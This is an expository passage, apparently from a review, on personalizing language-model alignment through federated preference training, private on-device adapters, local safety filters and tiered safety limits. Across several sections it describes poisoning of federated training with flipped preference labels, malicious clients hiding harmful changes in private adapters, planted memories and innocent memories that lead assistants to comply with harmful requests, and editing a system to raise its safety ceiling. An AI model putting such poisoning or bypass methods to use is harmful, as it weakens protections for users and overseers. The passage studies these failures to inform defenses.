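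Training each annotator's copy on someone else's choices would help separate the two explanations. If accuracy improved just as much, the gain would be general. Eldagla and colleagues made a similar comparison for weighted-sum models, but Kim and colleagues do not report one for FedGD.

The results still give a rough estimate of how much personal taste the models could have learned. As with CreativePreferences, only accuracy above chance counts as signal. FedGD's final accuracy with Gemma is 22.35 points above chance, and local training contributed 2.06 of those points, or about 9%. Measured against the best shared model before local training, FedGD's gain is 1.06 points, or 5%. For FedAvg, local training contributed 0.18 of 21.47 points, or less than 1%.

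Therefore, at most about a tenth of what these models could predict was personal, and perhaps almost none. This is at the low end of the earlier estimate that personalization could add three to nine points on TL;DR. That estimate applies to annotators who had met to agree on what makes a good summary. People choosing responses for their own use may differ more, but we can't tell how much from this experiment.

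## Private adapters that never leave the device

In Kim and colleagues' method, clients train one shared model, and each adapts its own copy at the end. Jiang and Sarkar's method, pFedDPO (*Personalized Federated Direct Preference Optimization via LoRA Adapters*, 2026), keeps the shared and personal parts separate from the first round onward. Every client has the same base model plus a small private adapter. The server averages the clients' changes to the base model and never receives the adapters.

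The method uses DPO, so it has no separate reward model. Instead, the language model itself implies a score for each response:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here β is a constant, π is the probability that the trained model gives to response y, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability from a fixed reference model, usually the same model before preference training. A response scores highly if training has made it more likely. With a client's adapter attached, the scores depend on that client, so the base and adapter together act as a personal reward model.

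### One training round

Each round has four steps:

1. The server sends the current base model to the clients taking part.
2. Each client attaches the adapter it saved last time and takes a few DPO steps on its own preference pairs. Every step changes both the base and the adapter.
3. The client saves the adapter and sends the server only the change in the base.
4. The server averages these changes and adds the result to the base.

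A rank-8 adapter for a 768-by-768 matrix has 12,288 weights, while the full matrix has 589,824. In the experiments, Jiang and Sarkar adapted six larger matrices, each 768 by 2,304, so a client's adapter has 147,456 weights in total, or about 0.2% of the model's 82 million.

The client keeps this small part on the device but uploads a change to all the base weights in every round. Jiang and Sarkar warn that such an update may reveal more about the client's data than the smaller updates other methods send. Keeping the adapter on the device therefore doesn't guarantee that the preferences it was trained on stay private.

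The fragmentation objection is weaker here because the adapter, like the clients' adapters in Kim and colleagues' work, isn't limited to weighting fixed components. But the training doesn't force personal preferences into the adapter and common ones into the base. The adapter and the base both change to fit the client's pairs, and averaging then dilutes any personal preferences that ended up in the base.

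### How adapters absorb disagreement

Jiang and Sarkar's main theorem is about how close the shared base gets to a point where more training would no longer improve it. Disagreement between clients keeps it from reaching that point, because each client's preference pairs pull the weights in a different direction. They measure disagreement as the average squared distance between a client's gradient and the mean gradient. In FedDPO, the same method without adapters, disagreement adds an error that extra rounds cannot remove at a fixed step size.

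Suppose a model has two adjustable weights and two clients have the gradients (3, 1) and (−3, 2). The mean is (0, 1.5) and the disagreement is 9.25. If each client's private adapter can fully make up for the first weight, the clients' gradients for the base become (0, 1) and (0, 2), and the disagreement falls to 0.25.

An adapter gets only a few training steps per round, so it never learns quite as much as it could, and this distorts the update that the client sends. The theorem adds an error term for the distortion, so pFedDPO has a better guarantee than FedDPO only if the reduction in disagreement outweighs that term. This is harder with smaller step sizes, which reduce the harm from disagreement, and therefore the possible benefit of adapters, but don't scale down the theorem's adapter error term.

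Even the reduction is uncertain. Jiang and Sarkar prove only an approximate version of it, for clients whose adapters act on the same set of directions in the weights. They acknowledge that separately trained adapters generally do not act on the same set.

A larger adapter is not always better. Raising an adapter's rank lets it absorb more of the disagreement between clients, but only until it covers all the directions in which they differ. An adapter on the attention matrices cannot absorb disagreement in the rest of the network, whatever its rank. Jiang and Sarkar also expect a larger adapter to be harder to train in a few steps, which would increase the error.

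### Five clients with no tastes of their own

The experiments used DistilGPT-2, a very small language model, and five clients with 120 preference pairs each. In one dataset, SHP, the preferred response is the Reddit comment with the higher score. In the other, hh-rlhf, paid annotators chose between chatbot responses. The table gives approximate results on SHP after 80 rounds. The gradient norm, which is the length of the gradient, approaches zero as training converges.

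| Training | Gradient norm | Loss | Accuracy on training pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on pooled pairs | 0.70 | 0.10 | 75% |
| FedDPO | 0.20 | 0.05 | 82% |
| pFedDPO | 0.02 | 0.06 | 80% |

Training converged better with private adapters, but the clients ranked about 12 fewer pairs out of 600 correctly. The pooled model is a weak baseline because it learned from four pairs per step, while the five clients together learned from 20. On hh-rlhf, Jiang and Sarkar report 95% for pFedDPO and 92% for FedDPO. However, their client-by-client results for the same setup average 90% to 92%, which would erase pFedDPO's lead.

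These accuracy figures come from the training pairs, and each client trained on its 120 pairs about eight times, so high accuracy may reflect memorization. A more basic problem is that the clients are shares of one dataset, not people. The paper's main text describes their data as differing systematically, but its limitations section says the researchers divided the pairs at random. The shares therefore differ only by chance, and the adapters had no client-specific preferences to learn.

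The measured disagreement on SHP fell from about 1,500 to between 150 and 200. This may support the theory, but gradients and the distances between them also shrink as a model fits its training data. Jiang and Sarkar accept that they cannot separate the two effects. They propose measuring disagreement with the adapters switched on and off at the same point in training.

There is also little evidence for an ideal rank. On SHP, rank 4 gave the highest accuracy and rank 16 the lowest, but all four ranks tested scored between 78% and 82%, and each was run only once. On hh-rlhf, rank made almost no difference to accuracy.

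### Adapters trained on real histories

A better test would train an adapter on one person's past choices, check it on their later ones and compare it with an adapter trained on another person's choices. Geyko, Mosbach and Brinkmann (2026) ran this test on seven tasks in *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone*, but instead of reward models they used language models that predict what a user wrote or chose. They started with a model that had learned each task from many users, then added a rank-8 adapter for each person.

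The clearest gain was in predicting which tags people gave to films. An adapter trained on the person's own history raised accuracy over all questions by 12.7 points, from 36.1% to 48.8%. Training on another user's history added only 1.2 points, so most of the improvement came from using the person's own history.

A few people account for much of the gain. When every user counts equally, the gain is 3.0 points, compared with 1.0 when another person's history is used. In a repeat of the test on an iPhone 17 Pro, the eight users with at least 100 records gained 17 points on average, while groups with shorter histories gained between 0 and 4. Personal adapters improved news categorization and headline writing by less than one point.

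This is good evidence that an adapter can learn something specific to a person, given enough data, but it isn't evidence of tacit knowledge, because nobody compared the adapters with written descriptions of how these people tag films. An adapter may have learned only that someone always uses the same few tags, which that person could have described in a sentence.

### What companies ship and what researchers propose

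Geyko and colleagues report that the language models on today's phones have the same weights for every user. Apple's documentation fits this description. Until recently, Apple let app developers add adapters to the language model on its devices. In *Foundation Models adapter training*, Apple instructs them to train an adapter on a Mac or Linux machine and put the file, about 160 MB, on a server for users to download. The adapter belongs to the app, so it is not personal. In *Adapter Training Toolkit*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, a reply to a question about version 27 of its operating systems said that adapters were no longer supported.

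Microsoft has a similar arrangement for Phi Silica, a language model built into Windows. According to *LoRA Fine-Tuning for Phi Silica*, developers train an adapter in Microsoft's cloud, ideally on at least a few thousand examples, and then download it. The code for loading the adapter is still marked experimental.

Google trains language models on users' phones, but the resulting models are shared across users. Xu and Zhang (2025) write in *Synthetic and federated* that every production language model in Google's Gboard keyboard trained on user data uses federated learning with differential privacy, which adds noise to limit what a model can reveal about any one user.

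The shipped product closest to a private adapter is Apple's Personal Voice, available since September 2023 for people at risk of losing their speech. The user records 150 sentences, and the device fine-tunes a speech model overnight. Apple says the whole process takes place on the device. The model captures something few people could describe in words, but it learns how a person sounds rather than which responses they prefer.

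Private adapters for language models are still at the research stage. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order LoRA Training with Phone NPUs*, built a system that trains one overnight on a phone's AI processor, pausing when the phone gets hot or its owner needs it. Augenstein, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization*, propose replacing training on the phone with a shared network that generates an adapter directly from examples of a person's writing. The network relies on patterns learned across many users, so the fragmentation objection applies again, but an auditor could feed it invented histories and test the resulting adapters.

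Augenstein and colleagues, most of them at Google, argue that ordinary adapter training is infeasible on phones for the best on-device models. Geyko and colleagues did train adapters this way for a 3-billion-parameter model. Training on a history of 405 records took 1.74 hours and 47% of a battery charge, and the app had to stay open with the screen on. Training on 987 records drained a full battery before it finished. Shorter histories are much easier, and half of the film-tagging adapters took three minutes or less.

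pFedDPO would ask far more of a phone because its clients also train the base. At 16-bit precision, the weights, gradients and optimizer values for 3 billion parameters take about 24 GB, while the iPhone stopped any app that used more than about 6 GB. A hospital with its own servers could run the method as designed. A phone could train the private adapter but not the shared base.

### What the server can no longer see

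Jiang and Sarkar acknowledge that an adapter can hold harmful or biased preferences that averaging would have moderated, and that the server cannot inspect it. A malicious client could also send damaging changes to the base while its adapter hides their purpose. Jiang and Sarkar recommend monitoring the content of adapters or auditing them periodically, but do not explain how to do this when an adapter never leaves its device.

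pFedDPO makes the problem worse because a well-trained adapter absorbs the part of a client's disagreement that it can express, and the client uploads only the rest. If the adapter can express a preference for dangerous answers, that preference may leave little trace in the updates the server receives. When the method works better, the updates reveal less about unusual clients. As with FedGD, tests of the shared model alone would miss the problem, and Jiang and Sarkar ran no safety tests on the base and adapter together.

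App adapters avoid this difficulty because one developer trains one adapter for many users and can test it before release. Apple tells developers to check adapters for safety, and Microsoft tells them to monitor and audit the tuned model's outputs. With a private adapter, that responsibility falls to the phone's owner.

### What a holder could disclose

The holder of an adapter could report how it behaves without handing it over. Suppose an auditor publishes pairs of responses, each containing a refusal and a dangerous answer. The holder's device scores every pair with the adapter detached and again with it attached, then reports how often the refusal scores higher in each case. If the refusal scores higher only when the adapter is detached, the adapter is causing the problem, and the holder has to retrain or delete it. If the refusal scores lower in both cases, the problem is in the base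 model, which the server can correct for everyone. Reporting only the totals would also reveal little about the holder's harmless tastes.

Holders could train their adapters to pass a fixed test, or run the test with a different adapter from the one they normally use. Auditors could reduce the first risk by sending new questions each time. To address the second, holders could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the adapter in advance, but this proves only that a particular file exists. Showing that the reported scores came from that file would require a further safeguard, such as secure hardware that runs the test and signs the result.

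Disclosure would most help holders who want a safe model and do not know that theirs has a fault, such as refusals weakened by fine-tuning. Someone who wants dangerous answers can decline the test. Results also go out of date, because each round of pFedDPO changes the base under every adapter, including those of clients that did not take part. A report would therefore have to identify the versions of both the base and the adapter, and the holder would have to repeat the test after either changed.

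## When unsafe local data cannot be filtered centrally

Testing a private adapter requires its holder's cooperation and can only find faults after training has caused them. A developer who trains on pooled preference pairs can act earlier by removing those that reward help with dangerous requests. In federated learning, only the client sees its pairs, so the developer cannot filter them.

Developers also look at raw data to find ordinary mistakes. Augenstein, Ramaswamy and colleagues tested a partial substitute for this in *Generative Models for Effective ML on Private, Decentralized Datasets* (2019), using a simulated phone keyboard bug that joined the first two words of some sentences. They trained a second model across the devices, with noise added to protect each user, to generate examples of words the keyboard did not recognize. Its output included "i have" and "i am", which revealed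 the bug. This works for faults that affect many users, but noise that hides any one person's data would also tend to hide a few clients with unusual preference pairs. *TechDispatch on Federated Learning* (2025), published by Spain's data protection agency (AEPD) and its EU counterpart, adds that nobody can check one client's data against another's.

### How ordinary data weakens refusals

*FedDetox* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes "unintended data poisoning", in which clients' private data weaken a shared model's refusals although nobody means any harm. The data might include angry emails, old chat logs or text copied from the web. If a preference pair rewards a detailed answer to a harmful request, the client's copy of the model becomes more likely to give such answers, and averaging the clients' models passes the change on to everyone.

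Even training on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, as *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* describes, and *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) found that adding harmful examples weakens them further. To learn why harmless data have this effect, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataShield*, compared the internal activity of the language model Llama 3 before and after training on such data. The model could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, but it had become more likely to comply with any request. On one test, training on 10,000 examples from the Dolly dataset raised its rate of compliance with harmful requests from 13% to 79%.

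Central filtering would not fully prevent this. Zhang and colleagues rated examples from the Dolly collection with Llama Guard 3, Meta's 8-billion-parameter model for labelling text as safe or unsafe. Llama 3 complied with 67% of harmful requests after training on the 1,000 examples rated safest, but only 37% after training on 1,000 random ones. With another collection, Alpaca, the safest-rated examples did less damage than random ones. Removing the worst fifth of the data with the researchers' own filter, which identifies examples that push the model towards compliance, reduced the 79% only to 60%. These models learned by imitating answers, and DPO may affect refusals differently.

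### The FedDetox experiment

Zhu and colleagues simulated ten clients training the chatbot Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. In each of 100 rounds, two clients each trained a LoRA adapter with DPO on their own preference pairs, and the server averaged the two adapters into a shared one.

Of about 16,000 prompts, 40% were harmful. Some of the harmful pairs were made by reversing the chosen and rejected labels in hh-rlhf, the chatbot dataset also used to test pFedDPO. This makes the test harsher than the word "unintended" suggests. Someone with innocent motives might occasionally prefer the more harmful of two responses, but these simulated clients consistently preferred the response the original annotators had rejected.

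The table shows how often each model complied with different kinds of request. Lower is better in every row except the last.

| Requests | Original model | Trained without a filter | Trained with FedDetox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful requests | 10.8% | 30.8% | 14.0% |
| Disguised harmful requests, fixed set | 83.6% | 78.5% | 74.8% |
| Disguised harmful requests, adapted to the model | 67.0% | 77.0% | 61.0% |
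| Unsafe prompts from XSTest | 24.0% | 44.0% | 25.0% |
| Safe prompts from XSTest | 92.8% | 97.2% | 94.4% |

Unfiltered training nearly tripled compliance with direct harmful requests, and FedDetox prevented most of the increase. The results for disguised requests are less clear. The original model already failed most of these tests, and unfiltered training slightly improved the model's result on the fixed set of questions. The adapted test used only 100 questions, so FedDetox's six-point improvement over the original model could be due to chance.

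XSTest, which checks for excessive refusals, includes safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones. FedDetox did not make the model refuse more of these than it had originally.

For general abilities, there is also a comparison with federated training on harmless pairs alone.

| Test | Original model | Harmless pairs only | No filter | FedDetox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) | 46.9% | 45.8% | 33.9% | 38.9% |
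| General knowledge (MMLU) | 59.6% | 60.0% | 57.9% | 59.1% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 60.7% | 56.8% | 53.5% | 55.4% |

On knowledge and mathematics, FedDetox came within 1.4 points of training on harmless data alone. On TruthfulQA, it recovered less than half of the 11.9 points lost when harmful data was included.

Zhu and colleagues compared their method with the original model and with federated training on harmless pairs. The paper's abstract describes the method as about as safe as "centralized baselines", but they did not train a model on pooled, centrally filtered data. The experiment cannot show how much safety is lost by moving the filter from a server to the clients' devices.

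### A filter on every device

Llama Guard 3 is too large for most phones, so Zhu and colleagues trained MobileBERT, a language model with 25 million parameters, to imitate it. This technique, called distillation, used about 14,000 prompts and minimized the loss

$$L = \alpha T^2\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{small}} \,\|\, p_{\text{large}}) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(y, p_{\text{small}})$$

The first term measures how far the small model's probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe" are from the large model's. The constant T softens both sets of probabilities, which helps the small model learn how confident the large one is. The second term penalizes predictions that differ from the correct label y, and α sets the balance between the two terms. The researchers used y to correct Llama Guard where it had labelled a prompt safe that they knew was unsafe.

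Before training, each client runs the small model on its prompts to estimate the probability that each one is unsafe. If the probability exceeds a threshold, the client builds a new preference pair, with a standard refusal as the chosen response and the original response as the rejected one, so that training on the harmful example teaches refusal.

Discarding flagged pairs worked much less well than replacing them with refusals. Compliance with direct harmful requests was 25.6% with discarding, 14.0% with replacement and 30.8% with no filter. Zhu and colleagues say this is because a model needs examples of what to refuse. But they also report that training on harmless pairs alone, which is all a perfect filter would leave, was about as safe as FedDetox. The filter therefore probably missed many harmful pairs, and the added refusals made up for them.

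They do not report the filter's accuracy. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) measured the accuracy of other small models distilled from Llama Guard 3. The model closest in size to the filter, with 22 million parameters, wrongly flagged 20.7% of harmless prompts, compared with 4.8% for Llama Guard. Many of these prompts were chosen to look dangerous, so the rate should be lower on everyday text. Llama Guard and the two distilled models tested on harmful prompts each missed between 23% and 29% of them.

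A larger filter could reduce the false alarms. A distilled model with 500 million parameters wrongly flagged only 3.8% of harmless prompts, and a device that can train a 1.5-billion-parameter chatbot could probably run it. *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* (2024) describes a one-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard that Meta compressed for phones.

### Is a 40% share realistic?

Real conversations contain far less harmful material than the simulation. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collected chatbot conversations that people had shared publicly, and OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 2.9% of the users' messages. It cites rates of 3.1% and 6.1% for two older collections checked with the same tool. *WildChat* (2024) reports 10.5% for one of these collections, counting a message as toxic if either of two classifiers flags it. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023), which describes the other, found potentially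 harmful content in 5% of conversations, rather than messages, and warns that the moderation tool may miss a lot of harmful content.

These figures could be too low for private data, because people may write differently when they expect others to read their messages. They could also be too high, because a flagged message weakens refusals only if the person preferred a harmful response to it. Most of the messages the moderation tool flagged in WildChat were sexual, and some developers may not want a model to refuse those. A 40% share is plausible only for an unusual client.

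A lower share would reduce the damage from unfiltered training, but a larger proportion of the filter's interventions would be mistaken. Suppose a filter catches 75% of harmful prompts and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, close to Llama Guard's performance in Cruz Filho and colleagues' tests. The table shows what would happen to 16,000 pairs.

| | 40% harmful | 5% harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful pairs replaced with refusals | 4,800 | 600 |
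| Harmful pairs missed | 1,600 | 200 |
| Harmless pairs replaced with refusals | 480 | 760 |
| Share of replacements that are mistakes | 9% | 56% |

At the more realistic share, over half of the new refusals would be to harmless prompts. FedDetox's good result on safe prompts might not hold at that share, and Zhu and colleagues tested only the 40% share.

### Clients that do not run the filter

The server distributes the filter but cannot verify that clients use it. An old phone might skip it to save power, or a hospital might turn it off because it flags too many medical questions. If two of the ten clients did not run the filter and the server selected two clients at random each round, at least one unfiltered client would take part in 38% of rounds.

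*Safe-FedLLM* (Tao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of the damage. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model across clients, some of which had only unsafe data. In one set of runs, the share of harmful requests that the model handled safely fell from 91% to 61% when a fifth of the clients had unsafe data, and to 46% when half did. The experiment was designed to study clients that corrupt a model on purpose, but the same data would do the same damage whatever the motive. Two unfiltered clients in FedDetox would probably do less harm, since most of their pairs would be harmless and the other eight clients would train the model to refuse.

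A server can look for signs of unsafe training in the weights that clients return. When three in ten clients had unsafe data, the best version of Tao and colleagues' detector raised the share of safe responses from 52% to 92%. But the detector must examine each client's update separately, which secure aggregation prevents. It may also work less well when every client has a mixture of safe and unsafe pairs, because no client's update is clearly good or bad.

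Another option is to require clients to prove that they ran the filter. Secure hardware could authenticate an adapter's test results, and *Towards an Accountable and Reproducible Federated Learning* (2022) suggests it could also certify which code a client used. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) also discusses zero-knowledge proofs, which let a client prove a statement about its data without revealing the data. Either method might show that a client applied the filter, but not that the filter classified the prompts correctly.

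### A central standard on local data

FedDetox leaves the data with clients but takes away some of their control over what the model learns from it. Every device applies the same classifier, and a flagged pair trains the model against the response that the person preferred. Suppose staff at a needle exchange, perhaps drawing on years of experience, prefer a frank answer about safer injecting to a vague warning. If the classifier flags the question, the model is instead trained to prefer a refusal to the frank answer.

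Overriding a local preference is justified if the preferred response would help someone build a weapon. But the filter checks only the prompt, so it cannot distinguish a careful answer to an alarming question from a dangerous answer. It also misses harmful responses to innocent-looking prompts. Zhu and colleagues' examples of risky private data include a developer debugging vulnerable code and a user discussing a sensitive political topic. A good assistant should be able to help both.

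The central standard is open to dispute. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) compared three safety classifiers using a measure on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Two agreed with each other at 0.60, but Llama Guard agreed with them at only 0.34 and 0.30. Of the sentences that Llama Guard flagged after simpler filters had passed them, about two-thirds were labelled as privacy or intellectual property problems. A developer who distilled a different classifier would therefore override different choices, which might help or hurt communities that value some rough language, as those in VASTU did.

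Filters also make more mistakes in some languages and communities than in others. *TWGuard* (2026) found that Llama Guard 3 missed 44% of unsafe examples from Taiwan, and about 69% of those misses used a form of rhetorical question common in local internet slang. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), Llama Guard 3 flagged fewer than 10% of requests for misinformation in Igbo, compared with 30% to 50% or more in many other languages. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) also describes the opposite error, where classifiers flag harmless dialect, banter and reclaimed slurs because they share vocabulary or grammar with abuse. Making a filter less sensitive to a dialect reduces false alarms but leaves its speakers less protected. A small model trained to imitate Llama Guard may inherit these weaknesses.

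The researchers found these errors by comparing the classifier's output with examples whose correct labels they knew. A developer with a central filter can check a sample of the training data in the same way. With FedDetox, both the flagged and the missed pairs stay on the device, so the developer cannot check them. Clients could report how many prompts the filter flagged in each language, but a low count for Igbo might mean either that the filter missed harmful prompts or that people wrote few of them. Clients could also review their own flagged pairs, which FedDetox replaces automatically. The needle exchange's staff could then restore their frank answer, but someone else could restore a dangerous one.

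## Central safety limits with local preferences

A group that shares a model could avoid some of these disputes by deciding in advance which choices people may make for themselves. In *Personalisation within bounds*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) proposed a three-tier version of this division for language models that adapt to individual users.

| Tier | What it covers | Who is in charge |
|---|---|---|
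| One | Content that is very likely illegal, such as terrorist material or threats of violence | The law sets the limit and the model's provider must enforce it |
| Two | Restrictions and requirements that reflect an organization's values | The model's provider, or a company that builds an app on the model |
| Three | Personal preferences | The user |

A lower tier can't override a higher one. If the provider rules out advice on making bombs, neither an app company nor a user can allow it. Limits can also be requirements, such as presenting several viewpoints on a contentious topic even to someone who would rather read only one.

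Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, later described the tiers as nested boundaries. Users can shape a model only within the limits set by law and by the organization. Only the legal limits apply to everyone within a country. Organizations set their own limits, so one company might let users align a model with far-left or far-right values while another allows only centrist positions.

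The proposal lets people decide matters such as tone and reading level, where they know best what they want and their choices create few risks for others. But most disputes in earlier sections concern the middle tier. Frank advice about safer injecting is probably legal, so the needle exchange could give it only if the model's provider had left that decision open. Kirk and colleagues criticize current training for letting a few developers and crowdworkers set norms for everybody, yet their own framework gives the most control to the model's provider, which they acknowledge is both an opportunity and a threat.

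They also point out that such limits are only goals until someone finds a way to enforce them. FedDetox tries to do this during training with an on-device filter, and two systems from 2026 try to do it when the model is in use.

### Policies that a deployer can switch off

Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) observe in *Compliance2LoRA* that users may need different safety policies because of their age, location or preferences. If each of n policies can be on or off, there are $2^n$ combinations, and training a separate model for each one soon becomes impractical.

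A single trained network produces an adapter for any combination of policies. A frozen language model first turns each written policy into a list of numbers. The network combines the lists for the active policies and generates the weights of a LoRA adapter, which is then added to the main model. Whoever deploys the model can turn policies on or off by changing a row of ones and zeros.

To create training examples, the researchers had the main model answer harmful prompts with and without the relevant policy in its instructions. They first trained the network to reproduce these answers, then trained it with DPO, swapping the chosen and rejected answers depending on whether the policy was on.

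The table shows how often Llama Guard 3 rated the answers safe with every policy enabled. The last column gives the average number of tokens the larger model had to process.

| Method | 1.5-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model | Tokens per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70.8% | 80.0% | – |
| All policies in the prompt | 87.5% | 93.6% | 2,082 |
| Separately trained model | 84.5% | 97.0% | 633 |
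| Compliance2LoRA | 90.1% | 97.6% | 577 |

The single network therefore does at least as well as separate training. Switching policies off works less precisely. After only the first stage of training, the larger model still gave safe answers to 90.9% of harmful prompts when the policy for that kind of harm was off. Getting the model to comply with violent and sexual requests was especially hard because the original model had already learned to refuse them.

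Compliance2LoRA fits Kirk and colleagues' second tier but not the first, because the deployer can turn off any or all of its policies. To supply the first tier, a provider would have to lock some policies in place. The design also adjusts limits rather than tastes. Every policy is a written text, so a community could not use the design to enforce a norm that its members recognize but cannot state.

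### A ceiling outside the user's reach

*CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) describes an assistant that remembers its user's preferences and updates its memory as they change. An attacker could exploit this by planting a false preference in a document that the assistant reads. The researchers therefore keep the safety limit separate from the memory.

For each request, the assistant writes several candidate responses, eight in the experiments. A personal reward model scores how much the user would like each one, $r_p$, and a separate classifier that never sees the memory scores its risk, $r_s$. The program picks the response with the highest value of

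$$\alpha\, r_p - \beta\, r_s \quad \text{among those with } r_s \le \tau$$

and refuses if no response qualifies. In the experiments, α was 1, β was 2 and the ceiling τ was 0.35.

A high enough utility can outweigh the penalty for risk, but not the ceiling. Suppose response A has a utility of 0.9 and a risk of 0.5, and response B has 0.6 and 0.1. The formula gives A −0.1 and B 0.4, so B wins. If the user's history later raises A's utility to 2, A's total becomes 1.0 and the penalty alone no longer stops it. The ceiling still rules A out because its risk of 0.5 is above the limit of 0.35. Keeping the risk score separate from the user's preferences could also limit the personalization tax, because a personal reward model that has become worse at judging safety cannot change that score.

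Hossain and colleagues tested the system on 480 simulated conversations, some of which set a user's wishes against a safety rule. Harmful requests in those conversations succeeded 8.0% of the time with the central safety limit in place, and removing the limit tripled that rate. Removing it also made the assistant follow genuine changes in preference four percentage points more often, so the limit reduces personalization somewhat.

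Memory can still make the assistant less safe with the ceiling in place. Every system in the comparison used the same ceiling and classifier, but harmful requests succeeded 13.5% of the time with a memory that favoured recent information and 9.8% of the time with no memory. The memory influences which candidate responses the assistant writes, and the ceiling stops only those the classifier recognizes as risky. Choosing among eight responses can also magnify the classifier's errors. If all eight are dangerous and the classifier independently has a 5% chance of missing each one, at least one gets through 34% of the time.

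In CAPTURE, the memory can stay on the user's device, where the user can read, correct or delete entries, while the developer sets the ceiling. This division works only if the user cannot edit the program that applies the ceiling. Hossain and colleagues assume that an attacker cannot modify the model's weights, but someone who runs the whole system on a laptop could raise the ceiling from 0.35 to 1.

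### Harmless memories and harmful requests

Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, studied whether truthful, innocent memories can weaken refusals. In their example, a user whose past conversations mention hiking makes a harmful request, and the assistant interprets it as a question about campfires and gives detailed instructions. Without the memory, the same model refuses. The researchers call this effect "intent legitimation".

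Their benchmark, PS-Bench, gives an assistant the conversation history of one of ten fictional people, covering topics such as work, hobbies and plans. The assistant retrieves three memories before answering each harmful request. The researchers tested five memory systems with five language models and counted how often an automatic judge found the answer harmful.

| Language model | No memory | With memory (range across five systems) |
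|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 24.5–29.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.1% | 26.8–29.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.8% | 19.9–24.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.6% | 14.0–22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0% | 21.4–30.9% |

Memory made every model less safe on average. To find out which memories caused this, Guo and colleagues added harmless conversations about a single theme, such as loneliness or money trouble. Harmful answers increased mainly when the theme matched the request, so the content of the memories mattered more than their number. The effect also varied between people when the researchers reworded requests to fit each person's life. It was largest for a woman who had lost close relatives and friends and relied on the assistant for emotional support, and smallest for a man who mostly talked about his daily routine.

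A short reminder not to use personal information to excuse an unsafe request reduced harmful answers by about 27% on average. With two of the three memory systems tested, GPT-4o-mini became safer than it had been without memory. The version without memory didn't get the reminder, though, so part of the improvement may come from greater caution in general. With the third system, the assistant also became noticeably worse at answering questions about the user's past.

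### When personal details improve safety

Wu, Sun and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Personalized Safety in LLMs*. Their PENGUIN benchmark has 14,000 scenarios about sensitive subjects such as health, money and relationships. In one, a user asks whether to leave a partner of five years whom they still love. The model answers once with only the question and once with the question and a profile of the user, which can include age, job, emotional state and any history of self-harm.

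The researchers rated each answer from 1 to 5 on its sensitivity to risk, its empathy and how well it suited the user. Across six language models, adding the profile raised the average from 2.8 to 4.0, a 43.2% improvement before rounding. The gain was between 37.5% and 45.6% in every domain.

Some of this improvement comes from the benchmark's design. One of the three ratings rewards answers that fit the user's circumstances, which a model can hardly give without knowing them. The researchers also had a language model write many of the questions to sound ordinary but be risky for the user described in the profile. The result is good evidence that models can use such information when it matters, but it doesn't measure how often it matters in everyday conversations.

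The two findings are compatible because the benchmarks test different risks. PENGUIN's questions are acceptable from almost anyone, but the user's situation can make an answer risky. PS-Bench's requests are harmful whoever makes them, and the user's situation is only an excuse for complying. The benchmarks also measure different things, so a rating of 4 for thoughtful advice doesn't show whether the same model would refuse to help with fraud. The same assistant could become more careful when a depressed user asks about a relationship and also more willing to give that user dangerous information.

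### Letting personal information tighten the limits

These results suggest a rule that works in one direction. An assistant could use what it knows about someone to add protection, but never to remove it. In CAPTURE's terms, the ceiling for user u would be

$$\tau_u = \min(\tau_{\text{central}},\ \tau_{\text{personal}})$$

A personal limit of 0.2 would replace the central limit of 0.35, and a personal limit of 0.8 would have no effect.

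*SafeCRS* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies limits of this kind to film and game recommendations. For example, a parent might want a film about a woman fighting monsters for an eight-year-old who is afraid of guns. *Resident Evil* matches the plot but would not suit the child, while *Coraline* meets both requirements. The program infers sensitivities from the conversation and calculates a film's risk from published content ratings. If someone wants to avoid violence and frightening scenes equally, a film that scores 3 out of 3 for violence and 2 out of 3 for frightening scenes has a risk of 5/6. If the film contains a specific trigger the person wants to avoid, such as an animal's death, its risk rises to 1 regardless of the other ratings. Training a model with these scores reduced unsuitable recommendations by up to 96.5% compared with the system that gave the best recommendations.

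Some personalized limits can loosen as well as tighten. *PSG-Agent* (2025) describes a guard that builds a profile of the user, gives each request a risk score from 0 to 100, and then allows it, allows it with safeguards, offers an alternative or refuses. Because the profile affects the score, an innocent hobby could lower it, as in PS-Bench.

Extra protection can also distort what users say. In *Personalized Pre-Decoding Alignment for Training-Free Toxicity Reduction*, Florea (2026) had a language model rewrite people's prompts to suit their sensitivity to offensive language. The model turned a statement against gay marriage into one in favour of it, which was less offensive but no longer expressed the user's opinion.

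A one-way rule also fails people who have a good reason to need more than the central limit allows. The needle exchange's staff could not get a frank answer by explaining their work, because the assistant cannot tell their explanation from a false one. Kirk and colleagues' second tier would handle this better. A company that builds an app for health services could verify who its users are and relax a restriction for all of them, if the model's provider had made that restriction optional. The decision would then rest with an organization that has local knowledge and that an auditor can contact.

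### One person's approval as a training signal

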